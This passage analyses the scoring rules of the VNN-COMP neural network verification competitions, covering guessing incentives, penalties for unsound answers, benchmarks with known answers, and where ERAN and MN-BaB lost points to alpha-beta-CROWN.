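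Adding up benchmark scores also favours tools that support many kinds of network. FastBATLLNN, a verifier for one special architecture, won its only benchmark in 2022 but came ninth of eleven overall, because it could not earn more than 100 points. The maximum overall score was 800 in 2021, 1,300 in 2022 and 2,400 in the main track of 2026, so raw totals from different years are not comparable.

If a tool's points on a benchmark are negative, its benchmark score is 0. In 2021, the organisers judged that Marabou, a verifier developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave 26 wrong answers, all on one benchmark. Marabou ended with −2,260 points there, while the best tool had 704. Marabou still came fifth, with an overall score of 339.0, which would have been 321 lower without the floor at 0. The floor prevents a bug on one benchmark from cancelling out a tool's results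 on the others, but once a tool's points on a benchmark are below 0, further wrong answers there don't lower its score.

### Hardware and tracks

The organisers match the machines by price rather than computing power. In 2022, they replaced the choice between one CPU machine and one GPU machine with a wider range, each costing about three dollars an hour, plus a much weaker machine. Three of these machines have remained available since 2023.

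| Machine | Processor cores (virtual) | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | none |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | V100, 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | A10G, 24 GB |

Several teams complained in 2021 that they could not get a strong CPU and a strong GPU together, and the g5 machine largely solved this. MN-BaB ran on the p3 machine in 2022, with only 8 cores for its CPU work. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the g5 machine and the other three used the m5.

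The organisers have also changed how they decide which benchmarks count towards the score. In each year from 2021 to 2023, they left some benchmarks unscored, including ACAS Xu in 2022. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scored tracks, each with its own ranking. The participating teams now vote on the benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, and any others with at least one vote form the extended track. The regular track had 12 benchmarks in 2024 and 24 in 2026, while the extended track had 8 in 2024 and 6 in 2026.

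### Two results that depended on seconds

Loading a machine-learning library and acquiring a GPU can take about five seconds, which is longer than many proofs on small networks take. When speed earned points, the organisers therefore subtracted each tool's start-up time. They ran every tool on trivial networks and used its shortest running time as the start-up time.

This put ERAN at a disadvantage in 2021, because it ran two benchmarks on the CPU and the others on the GPU. It took 3.7 seconds to start on the CPU and 7.1 seconds on the GPU. The scoring subtracted the shorter time on every benchmark, so a GPU proof that took one second after start-up counted as 4.4 seconds. The rules treated all times below one second as one second and times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. ERAN could therefore easily miss a bonus because of the extra 3.4 seconds.

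| How the organisers measured start-up time | ERAN | OVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Once per tool | 581.1 | 582.0 |
| Separately for CPU and GPU | 643.4 | 581.8 |

The second method raised ERAN's score by 62.3 points, about 10 for each of the six scored benchmarks that ERAN ran on the GPU, although ERAN solved no additional instances. Under the first method, the order of the two tools also depended on how the organisers judged wrong answers. The organisers gave both tools third place.

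The speed bonuses also produced a tie in 2022 on SRI ResNet B, one of the MN-BaB team's two ResNet benchmarks.

| Tool | Instances solved | Fastest | Second fastest | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MN-BaB | 38 | 24 | 7 | 380 + 48 + 7 = 435 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 39 | 9 | 27 | 390 + 18 + 27 = 435 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB both received a benchmark score of 100. Under the 2023 rules, alpha-beta-CROWN would have beaten MN-BaB by 390 points to 380, and MN-BaB's benchmark score would have been 97.4.

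A tool that solved every instance could lose much more than this through speed alone. On FastBATLLNN's benchmark, VeriNet, from Imperial College London, solved the same 32 instances as FastBATLLNN. FastBATLLNN was fastest on all of them and won with 384 points, while VeriNet earned no speed bonus and got 320, for a benchmark score of 83.3. Without speed bonuses, a proof just before the deadline earns as many points as one in the first second, so the score better reflects how many instances a tool can solve.

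### When guessing pays

Consider a tool that answers "holds" on every instance without checking anything. Let v be the share of instances for which some other tool produces a valid counterexample, and P the penalty for a wrong answer. The guessing tool earns an average of

10·(1 − v) − P·v

points per instance, ignoring speed bonuses. This is positive if v is less than 10/(10 + P), which is 1/11 for a penalty of 100 and 1/16 for a penalty of 150. If the other tools find every counterexample, guessing therefore pays when more than 10/11 of the properties hold under the old penalty, or more than 15/16 under the new one.

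If the other tools miss some counterexamples, guessing can gain points even when many properties are false. Suppose 20 percent of the properties are false and the other tools refute a quarter of those. Then v is 5 percent, and with a penalty of 150 the guesser averages 2 points per instance. It gets 10 points for each wrong verdict that nobody refutes.

This problem arose in 2022 with CGDTest, a testing tool from the University of Waterloo. CGDTest starts from a random input and uses gradient descent to reduce a loss that reaches 0 when the input is a counterexample. Its team describes no method for proving that no counterexample exists, yet the tool often answered "holds". The table shows its results on the benchmark of large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. The last column gives the points recalculated with no speed bonus and a penalty of 150.

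| Tool | "Holds" credited | "Violated" credited | Wrong | Points in 2022 | Points under 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 69 | 0 | 0 | 813 | 690 |
| CGDTest | 95 | 0 | 3 | 725 | 500 |
| MN-BaB | 60 | 3 | 0 | 674 | 630 |
| VeriNet | 48 | 3 | 0 | 540 | 510 |

CGDTest answered "holds" on all 98 instances of the benchmark. It was wrong on three and still finished second, ahead of MN-BaB. No tool had refuted the other 95 answers, but alpha-beta-CROWN had proved only 69 properties, and its later BICCOS method proved 72. Under the 2023 rules, CGDTest would have come last of these four tools but would still have scored 72 percent of the winner's points without doing any verification.

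CGDTest came second on two other benchmarks. On one that varied the lighting in CIFAR-10 images, it gave one known wrong answer and scored 731 points to alpha-beta-CROWN's 736. On SRI ResNet A, it had no penalties and scored 352, behind alpha-beta-CROWN's 356 but ahead of MN-BaB's 343. The organisers credited it with 26 "holds" answers on SRI ResNet A, six more than alpha-beta-CROWN.

CGDTest came fifth overall with a score of 408.4, despite 41 known wrong answers. Its negative results on four benchmarks counted as 0. If they had counted in full, its overall score would have been about −151 and it would have come last.

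Benchmark design can encourage tools to guess "holds". For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed every image for which a standard attack found a counterexample and every image that plain CROWN could verify. This makes the benchmark harder for real verifiers, but it also removes most of the instances on which guessing "holds" would be wrong. By contrast, the 2026 version of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had 200 instances, and several tools found counterexamples to 33 of them. Always answering "holds" there would have produced a large negative total.

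A tool can also report a wrong "holds" by mistake. In 2023, the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of Vision Transformers (ViTs), again without images that an attack could solve. Marabou reported "holds" on every instance, and no participant found a counterexample. The alpha-beta-CROWN team later found that Marabou's results were unsound. According to Brix and colleagues, the optimiser Gurobi could report that no counterexample was feasible when one should have existed. Marabou finished second that year, only 8.6 points ahead of the French verifier PyRAT, which had not entered the ViT benchmark. Its second place may therefore have depended on these answers.

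In 2026, SobolBox, a testing tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, gave unsound "holds" answers. It samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "holds" if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range can be wider, so this is not a proof, as its developer acknowledges. On ACAS Xu, it gave 115 "holds" answers without a penalty and received a benchmark score of 84.4. Other verifiers settled every instance, confirming that all 115 answers were correct. But on a benchmark of image-generating networks, it gave two wrong answers out of 21, and the penalty of 300 reduced its benchmark score to 0.

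The higher penalty therefore deters guessing when other tools find enough counterexamples, but a correct guess still earns as much as a proof. So does a correct answer based on statistical evidence, because the scoring rules have no separate category for such answers. In 2026, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

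### Deciding which answer is wrong

When two tools disagreed in 2021, the organisers had no counterexample to check. Bak and colleagues considered two ways to decide which answer was right. Voting treats the majority answer as correct. The "odd-one-out" rule counts a tool as wrong only if it disagrees with all the others, and ignores the instance if only two tools finished it or if several support each answer. They used the second rule for the published benchmark scores. Either rule could penalise a tool for being the only one to find a difficult counterexample.

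Since 2022, a tool that answers "violated" has had to supply an input that violates the property. If this counterexample is valid, every tool that answered "holds" is wrong. If it is missing or invalid, the tool that answered "violated" receives the penalty.

This rule can also penalize a correct answer. On one instance of an aircraft-maintenance benchmark in 2022, alpha-beta-CROWN correctly answered "violated" and CGDTest answered "holds". Alpha-beta-CROWN had not saved its counterexample to disk, so it lost 100 points. Its team supplied a valid counterexample after scoring, but the penalty stood. That penalty alone reduced its benchmark score by 13.8, to 84.2.

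In 2026, a new tool called Agate had a similar fault, when a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples made them invalid. Agate had 955 incorrect results and an overall score of 0, although the organisers had credited it with 254 "holds" answers. The number of "incorrect results" is a poor measure of unsoundness, because it counts defective counterexample files as well as false proofs.

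| Year | Tools with the most incorrect results |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Marabou 26, Debona 14, NNV 12 |
| 2022 | CGDTest 41, VERAPAK 5 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT 35, NNV 35 |
| 2026 | Agate 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 |

All 35 of NeuralSAT's errors in 2023 came from misreading the constraints of one benchmark. A verifier that misreads constraints can prove the wrong property even if its mathematics is sound. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one incorrect result in each of 2022, 2023 and 2026, and the one in 2022 was due to the missing file.

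Even a supplied counterexample may be hard to judge. Counterexample files were supposed to contain both the input and the network's output, but some tools omitted the output or gave one that differed from the organisers' calculation. The rules did not cover these cases, so in 2023 the organisers decided to ignore the reported outputs and compute their own by running the network on the inputs.

Rounding is harder to handle because it can make a tool's calculation differ slightly from the organisers'. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the required conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the verification problem. In the small network of the earlier sections, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1] and y is at most 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0, for which y is 2.0002. This would count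 as a valid counterexample to y ≤ 2, even if another tool had correctly proved that property.

The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the allowed region. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with fixed software versions and sort the result into one of three categories.

| Output in the reference run | Points for "violated" | Effect on tools that answered "holds" |
|---|---|---|
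| Violates the property exactly | 10 | They are wrong |
| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| Misses by more | −150 | None |

The organisers now reject x1 = 1.0001. But a tool can still earn 10 points with the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, which gives exactly y = 2, because that is close enough to a violation of y ≤ 2. A tool that proves the property also earns 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. It protects correct proofs from invalid counterexamples, but it sometimes rewards two contradictory answers.

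### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing tools cannot expose a false "holds" if none of them finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training networks to contain planted counterexamples. The hard part was hiding these from the attacks that most verifiers run first, so that a verifier would have to attempt a proof.

1. Choose a set of inputs and a perturbation size ε. For half of the inputs, pick a random perturbation within ε and a random wrong class. The other half have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.
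2. Train the network to choose the wrong class at each planted counterexample, but only by a small margin. Ordinary training would keep increasing the margin and make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks everywhere else. Each new round of this training tended to undo its resistance to earlier perturbations, so the method keeps a window of recent ones and trains on them together.
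4. Discard any planted instance that did not become a real counterexample, or that a stronger attack can solve.

The result was 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks include convolutional, fully connected and Transformer models, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. Zhou and colleagues used them to find real bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Hidden counterexamples provide stronger evidence than a disagreement between tools, because the right answer is certain. The bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN are also notable because several of the researchers had worked on that verifier.

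The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a version for the competition. That version had one simple network and only false properties, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, so any "holds" answer probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 instances on two networks, one of them residual.

The SAT ReLU benchmark, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, also has known answers, which come from logical formulas. Each instance starts from a formula in which every clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of the variables makes all its clauses true. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each.

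A network with one hidden layer encodes the formula. One way to do this uses a ReLU for each clause and two for each variable, which matches the network size that Ladner and colleagues give. For the clause "x1 or x2 or not x3", take

ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2).

If the variables are 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let the first output y1 be 1 minus the sum of these terms, so y1 is at least 1 exactly when all the clauses are true. The inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network also has to rule out fractions. For each variable x, the expression

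ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let the second output y2 be the sum of these expressions. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The competition file asks the verifier to find such an input or prove that there is none.

If other tools find the solutions, always answering "holds" on this benchmark would earn 500 points for the formulas without a solution and lose 7,500 for the others. Ladner and colleagues mention using known answers as the ground truth only as an idea for future competitions, so in 2026 a false "holds" went unpunished if no competitor found a counterexample, even on benchmarks meant to expose false proofs. This is a particular weakness for SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples are hard to find by design.

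### Proofs about the network that actually runs

A verifier can pass all these tests and still give a false guarantee about a network in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and allows for rounding in its own calculations. A practically sound verifier bounds the outputs the network can produce on the computers that run it, where the order of operations may vary from run to run.

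The paper proves that interval analysis and related methods, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. It also describes networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the precision of its arithmetic or the order of its additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier it tested was vulnerable.

The sum 2^−24 + 1 − 1 from the section on ERAN, which can come out as 0 or 2^−24, shows how such a network could work. Multiplying the result by 2^24 gives a switch that is 0 on one machine and 1 on another, and later layers can use the switch to change the network's answer. In exact arithmetic the switch is always 1, so a proof about the exact network would not cover the behaviour when the switch is 0.

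The fixed software versions of 2026 make the organisers' check of a counterexample repeatable, but they do not solve this problem, because other machines may compute different outputs. Verifiers also earn no points for covering those machines. ERAN's safer arithmetic slowed its proofs in 2021, when speed still earned a bonus. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that full practical soundness would require substantially more computation, which a competition with time limits discourages.

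Checks inside the verifier can help catch ordinary bugs. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that entered in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error even if no counterexample to the property is known, but agreement on the samples does not prove that the bounds are right for every input.

A more complete solution would be for verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers could then reject a false "holds" without waiting for another tool to refute it. Such verifiers exist, but Zhou and colleagues note that the method they cite works with only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal.

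## Where did ERAN and MN-BaB lose points to alpha-beta-CROWN between 2020 and 2022?

ETH's verifiers found as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN in both 2021 and 2022, but they proved far fewer properties. ERAN finished 136 points behind in 2021, and MN-BaB finished 257 points behind in 2022. A few benchmarks account for most of the difference each year.

### The unranked competition of 2020

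No tool could lose points in 2020, because the first VNN-COMP was announced as a friendly competition without rankings. The organisers chose this format because the field was so young, and they mainly wanted to share and standardise benchmarks. ERAN was one of eight tools, and alpha-beta-CROWN did not take part. According to the VNN-COMP benchmark repository, most of the networks classified MNIST or CIFAR images, except for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

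All the teams used only CPUs, but Brix and colleagues report that their machines had from 4 to 40 of them and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so running times from that year are a poor guide to which method was faster. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group that entered VeriNet and Venus, described both as among the top performers on several benchmarks.

The beta-CROWN paper used ERAN's 2020 results on the CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep for comparison. ERAN was strong but slow on these networks. With an hour per property, it timed out far less often than BaBSR, but it averaged 546 seconds even on Deep, where it solved every property.

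Its slowness became a problem in 2021, when most instances had a time limit of two to seven minutes and those in oval21 had twelve.

### ERAN's losses in 2021

The top four in 2021 were alpha-beta-CROWN with 779.7 points, VeriNet with 705.0, ERAN with 643.4 and OVAL with 581.8. ERAN and OVAL shared third place, but these totals come from the scoring method that favoured ERAN, which used separate start-up times for its CPU and GPU modes.

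The table compares ERAN with alpha-beta-CROWN on the eight scored benchmarks, using results from Bak and colleagues. The last column shows how much each benchmark added to the gap between the two verifiers.

| Benchmark | Proofs, ERAN | Proofs, alpha-beta-CROWN | Score, ERAN | Score, alpha-beta-CROWN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21 | 6 | 12 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 36.6 |
| ERAN | 46 | 60 | 70.1 | 100 | 29.9 |
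| NN4Sys | 67 | 70 | 80.2 | 100 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 43 | 58 | 80.6 | 100 | 19.4 |
| MNIST FC | 34 | 49 | 84.7 | 100 | 15.3 |
| ACAS Xu | 125 | 138 | 78.8 | 90.7 | 11.9 |
| Marabou CIFAR-10 | 0 | 1 | 98.1 | 100 | 1.9 |
| VeriVITAL | 51 | 53 | 98.4 | 100 | 1.6 |

The Oval21 benchmark and ERAN's own benchmark account for almost half the gap. ERAN nearly matched alpha-beta-CROWN on Marabou CIFAR-10, where both tools found 52 counterexamples and there was almost nothing to prove, and on VeriVITAL, which consists of small MNIST classifiers with pooling layers.

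The winner of MNIST FC changed after the event. The award notice from VNN-COMP (2021) lists five category wins for alpha-beta-CROWN, but not MNIST FC, which SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* (2021) credits to VeriNet. In the final report, alpha-beta-CROWN leads MNIST FC with 772 points to VeriNet's 716, and ERAN is fifth.

ERAN usually solved an instance quickly or not at all. On the ResNet benchmark, it earned the bonus for the fastest tool on 36 of its 43 proofs, while alpha-beta-CROWN earned it on only 12 of 58. ERAN was also fastest on 47 of the 56 instances it settled on MNIST FC, and on 132 of 150 on CIFAR2020, an unscored benchmark. GPUPoly, ERAN's quick first stage, probably produced most of these proofs. Speed bonuses raised ERAN's ResNet benchmark score from 74.1 to 80.6.

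Plain CROWN's results can be used to estimate how much each tool's later stages added. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the ResNet benchmark, had found that plain CROWN could verify about half of the images that survived an attack on the smaller network and a third of those on the larger one. The benchmark drew 48 and 24 instances from such images, so plain CROWN should prove about 32 of the 72. GPUPoly's bounds are equally tight, so the same baseline applies to ERAN. On this estimate, ERAN's multi-neuron constraints and other refinements added about 11 proofs, while alpha-beta-CROWN's optimised slopes and branch and bound added about 26.

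There is good evidence that ERAN's fixed abstractions made it stop before the time limit on oval21. It solved 8 of the 30 instances, two of them with counterexamples. If it had used the full 720 seconds on each of the other 22, its average over all 30 would have been at least 528 seconds. The GCP-CROWN paper gives an average of 234 seconds, so ERAN must have stopped early on many instances.

The ERAN team proposed its own benchmark to compare activation functions. It has a ReLU network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, a sigmoid network with six such layers, and 36 images for each network. The time limit was 300 seconds, but PRIMA had averaged 395 seconds per image on an MNIST network with the same size, training and ε as the ReLU network. Even allowing for different hardware, ERAN therefore probably lacked the time to finish many proofs it could otherwise have found.

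ERAN ran this benchmark in CPU mode and earned no speed bonuses. VeriNet proved 48 properties and Debona, a variant of an older VeriNet, proved 47, so ERAN's 46 was a normal result for a strong tool. The outlier was alpha-beta-CROWN with 60. It also refined bounds with Gurobi, but then used branch and bound.

On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks that predict where a record is stored in a database, ERAN lost points mostly because it was slower. ERAN settled 71 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 75. But alpha-beta-CROWN was fastest on 73 instances, which earned it 146 of its 878 points in speed bonuses, while ERAN was fastest on none. Without speed bonuses, ERAN's score would have been about 95 instead of 80.2. ERAN's 64-bit arithmetic and its protection against rounding errors probably contributed to its longer times, although the results do not isolate their effect.

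### How much was the weak CPU to blame?

ERAN's team said the GPU machine's weak CPU held its tool back. That machine had 8 virtual processor cores, while the CPU machine had 48 but no GPU.

Alpha-beta-CROWN had the same 8 cores but could do most of its work without Gurobi, while almost everything ERAN did after GPUPoly depended on the CPU. The hardware therefore worsened an existing weakness in ERAN's design. VeriNet avoided the problem by running on the CPU machine and finished 61.6 points ahead of ERAN.

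The competition did not run ERAN on a machine with both a strong CPU and a strong GPU, so the size of the hardware's effect on its score is unknown. More cores would probably have helped most on ERAN's own benchmark and MNIST FC, where the networks are small and Gurobi was useful but slow. They would have helped less on oval21 if ERAN was already stopping before the deadline.

### MN-BaB's losses in 2022

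MN-BaB removed the main weakness of ERAN's design because it could keep splitting a problem until time ran out. It came second in 2022 with 1017.5 points, behind alpha-beta-CROWN (1274.9) and ahead of VeriNet (892.4). The table breaks down its gap to alpha-beta-CROWN, using the results in Müller and colleagues. A negative gap means MN-BaB was ahead.

| Benchmark | Proofs, MN-BaB | Proofs, alpha-beta-CROWN | Score, MN-BaB | Score, alpha-beta-CROWN | Gap |
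|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 5 | 14 | 39.2 | 100 | 60.8 |
| Carvana UNet | 19 | 39 | 44.7 | 100 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR bias field | 36 | 69 | 54.9 | 100 | 45.1 |
| NN4Sys | 106 | 152 | 63.4 | 100 | 36.6 |
| oval21 | 19 | 25 | 70.4 | 100 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 60 | 69 | 82.9 | 100 | 17.1 |
| MNIST FC | 53 | 66 | 83.5 | 100 | 16.5 |
| Reachability density | 22 | 22 | 89.5 | 98.8 | 9.3 |
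| SRI ResNet A | 18 | 20 | 96.3 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 193 | 193 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| SRI ResNet B | 27 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice (TLL) | 11 | 11 | 94.8 | 91.9 | −2.9 |
| Collins RUL | 16 | 15 | 98.3 | 84.2 | −14.1 |

The top four rows add up to 198 of the 257 points. Speed bonuses explain little of the overall gap, since removing them alone would still have left it at 234 points.

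Müller and colleagues give the running time for every instance a tool solved, but not the reason it failed on the others. The causes below are therefore inferences from the running times, the networks and the teams' descriptions of their tools.

MN-BaB probably lost points on VGGNet16 because of memory limits. VGGNet16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 13.6 million neurons, far more than any other network in the competition. The properties allow changes to between one and 95,000 input values. MN-BaB was faster than alpha-beta-CROWN on four of the five properties it proved, taking 2 to 5 seconds on each while alpha-beta-CROWN took almost 8. The fifth proof took MN-BaB 353 seconds, and it solved none of the other nine properties that alpha-beta-CROWN proved.

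Alpha-beta-CROWN needed only 7.87 seconds for one of those nine, about as long as for its easiest proofs, so it probably did not have to branch. MN-BaB's difficulty there must have been in computing a good enough first bound, before the search began. Limited GPU memory cannot fully explain this difficulty. Brix and colleagues write that networks of this size require particularly memory-efficient implementations, and MN-BaB's GPU had 16 GB, but VeriNet had 24 GB and proved exactly the same five properties. The verifier nnenum, from Stony Brook University, proved 11 on a machine with 256 GB of ordinary memory and no GPU.

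The benchmark had only 18 instances, and one more proof would have added at least 5.7 points to MN-BaB's overall score. MN-BaB therefore lost more points from nine missing proofs on this benchmark than from 46 on NN4Sys.

The points lost on **Carvana UNet** probably came from one of its two networks. Both networks label each pixel in a photograph as car or background. The property to verify is that at least about 90 percent of the pixels keep their correct label when the image changes slightly. One network has four convolutional layers, each followed by normalisation and a ReLU. The other adds an average-pooling layer, which shrinks the image, and a layer that enlarges it again.

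MN-BaB could not solve six instances on which alpha-beta-CROWN took between 6 and 9 seconds, but it solved five on which alpha-beta-CROWN took about 26 seconds, in 39 to 171 seconds. Slower speed alone does not explain this, because MN-BaB should then have solved the instances that were easiest for alpha-beta-CROWN. The most likely explanation is that the two groups belong to different networks and that MN-BaB could not handle one of them well. The MN-BaB team's list of supported layers includes max pooling but not average pooling or upsampling, while the alpha-beta-CROWN team lists average pooling. An unsupported or poorly supported layer would be consistent with both the times and the lists, although the published results do not show which network each instance used.

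**Slow or loose bounds after the first attempt on CIFAR bias field.** A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across an image. The VeriNet team built this benchmark by adding a layer in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so 16 numbers control the whole change. The combined network has 45,000 neurons.

MN-BaB proved 16 properties in about a second each, faster than any other tool. Its other 20 proofs took between 6 and 153 seconds. On one instance it needed 151 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN needed 6.06 and VeriNet 5.10. On another, those two tools took about 4 seconds, but MN-BaB found no proof within the five-minute limit.

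MN-BaB evidently computed its first bound quickly but was slow after that. Alpha-beta-CROWN probably settled many of these instances just by optimising slopes. MN-BaB could optimise slopes too, so either its refined bounds were looser here or each one took too long to compute. Its settings may also have suited this benchmark poorly. MN-BaB had several modes, including one that splits the input region, and its team chose among them by hand for each benchmark. With 16 inputs, it isn't obvious whether splitting the input region or splitting neurons is better.

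MN-BaB lost points on NN4Sys because of speed. The benchmark's 2022 version added networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 152 properties. The instances come in groups of increasing difficulty, and MN-BaB failed on the hardest instances in two groups. It solved the first 62 instances, missed the next 23, solved 44 more and missed the last 23.

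MN-BaB seems to have run out of time on the harder instances. In the last group, its time rose from 2.3 seconds to 256 seconds before it stopped proving instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN's times rose much more slowly, to 207 seconds on the final instance. Even where MN-BaB solved a whole group, it took about twice as long as alpha-beta-CROWN on the larger instances, for example 92 seconds instead of 43. Many of the specifications are lists of input ranges, each with its own permitted outputs, so harder instances probably contain longer lists. That would favor alpha-beta-CROWN, which can bound large batches of cases at once.

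The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed this benchmark with researchers at Northeastern University, which may have helped it prepare. However, all teams could tune their tools on the published instances, and ERAN had lost heavily the year before on a benchmark its own team proposed.

### Smaller losses, and the benchmarks where MN-BaB kept up

MN-BaB proved 13 fewer properties than alpha-beta-CROWN on MNIST FC, a set of small fully connected networks. Fourteen of MN-BaB's 53 proofs took between 95 and 202 seconds, including some of properties that other tools proved quickly. One took MN-BaB 95.4 seconds, VeriNet 1.8 and alpha-beta-CROWN 0.78. The 95-second minimum among these fourteen proofs suggests a slow preparatory step, perhaps the MILP refinement of individual neurons, which MN-BaB ran on its machine's 8 CPU cores.

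MN-BaB and alpha-beta-CROWN were almost equal on the two SRI ResNet benchmarks. MN-BaB proved the easiest properties in about 0.4 seconds, compared with about 2.6 for alpha-beta-CROWN, but it was slower on harder ones. Three instances that took alpha-beta-CROWN 20, 22 and 55 seconds took MN-BaB 107, 160 and 238. The bonuses from the easy instances gave MN-BaB its tie for first place on SRI ResNet B.

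MN-BaB also had a very fast first stage and a slower search on VGGNet16 and the bias-field benchmark. The search may have been slower partly because MN-BaB uses PRIMA's constraints and updates later layers after each split, which makes each bound tighter but slower to compute. On the SRI networks, the two approaches nearly balanced out because MN-BaB still solved most of the harder instances before the time limit.

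MN-BaB's two leads over alpha-beta-CROWN are little evidence that it could prove more. On TLL, both tools solved all 32 instances, and MN-BaB led because it was faster on more of them. On Collins RUL, the aircraft-maintenance benchmark, MN-BaB's 14.1-point lead would have been less than half a point without alpha-beta-CROWN's penalty for the unsaved counterexample.

### Proofs and counterexamples

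The gap in both years lies almost entirely in proofs.

| Year | Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Alpha-beta-CROWN | 177 | 589 |
| 2021 | VeriNet | 175 | 542 |
| 2021 | ERAN | 177 | 479 |
| 2021 | OVAL | 175 | 461 |
| 2022 | Alpha-beta-CROWN | 227 | 723 |
| 2022 | MN-BaB | 227 | 585 |
| 2022 | VeriNet | 228 | 526 |

The 2021 figures include the unscored CIFAR2020 benchmark, on which ERAN proved 107 properties and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 148. On the scored benchmarks alone, ERAN proved 372 and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 441, while they still found almost the same number of counterexamples (134 and 135).

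The leading tools all began with similar gradient-based attacks, whose success does not depend on how tight a tool's bounds are. Differences in relaxations, branching rules and GPU code therefore mainly affected what each tool could prove.

The totals are equal, but the tools' results differed on a few benchmarks. In 2022, MN-BaB found three counterexamples on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark that alpha-beta-CROWN missed, each in less than two seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN found two more than MN-BaB on the reachability benchmark, whose networks estimate how likely a physical system is to reach a given state, and one more on Collins RUL. On two reachability instances that both tools solved, MN-BaB took 271 and 393 seconds to find a counterexample, while alpha-beta-CROWN took about 5. MN-BaB's initial attack had probably failed on these instances, so it found the counterexamples only during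 its search.

Similar attacks can also miss the same counterexamples. The testing tool CGDTest found one on VGGNet16 after 642 seconds, but none of the top three verifiers did. Some instances that all three left undecided may therefore be false properties, on which tighter bounds would not have helped.

### Progress on oval21 and other repeated benchmarks

The 2021 and 2022 competitions both included Oval21, with 30 instances on the same three CIFAR-10 networks each year. The best tools proved 12 properties in 2021. In 2022, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 25 and MN-BaB proved 19, more than three times ERAN's 6.

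Some of this improvement may be luck, because the organisers drew new images in 2022. VeriNet improved too, from 11 proofs to 17. But GCP-CROWN's 23 proofs on the 2021 images were also about twice the best result in that year's competition, so most of alpha-beta-CROWN's progress seems real.

The evidence for MN-BaB is less clear. It produced 10 proofs on the 2021 images when the GCP-CROWN team ran it, and 19 on the 2022 images when its own team configured it. The 2022 images may have been easier, or the competition settings may have been better. Even 10 proofs would be a clear improvement on ERAN's 6.

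In 2022, MN-BaB was still six proofs behind alpha-beta-CROWN. Solver cuts probably account for most of that gap, since beta-CROWN without them proved only 20 properties on the 2022 images. MN-BaB was also slower, taking three to ten times as long on many instances that alpha-beta-CROWN solved in less than 13 seconds.

Two other benchmarks allow a similar comparison between years. The table gives the number of proofs by ETH's tool, then by alpha-beta-CROWN.

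| Benchmark | 2021: ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN | 2022: MN-BaB and alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| oval21 | 6 and 12 | 19 and 25 |
| MNIST FC | 34 and 49 | 53 and 66 |
| CIFAR2020 (unscored) | 107 and 148 | 93 and 95 |

The number of properties ETH's verifiers proved rose from 50 to 76 percent of alpha-beta-CROWN's total on oval21, from 69 to 80 percent on MNIST FC, and from 72 to 98 percent on CIFAR2020. It fell on ACAS Xu, which suits rather different methods. ERAN had proved 125 properties there to alpha-beta-CROWN's 138, while MN-BaB proved 110 to alpha-beta-CROWN's 139.

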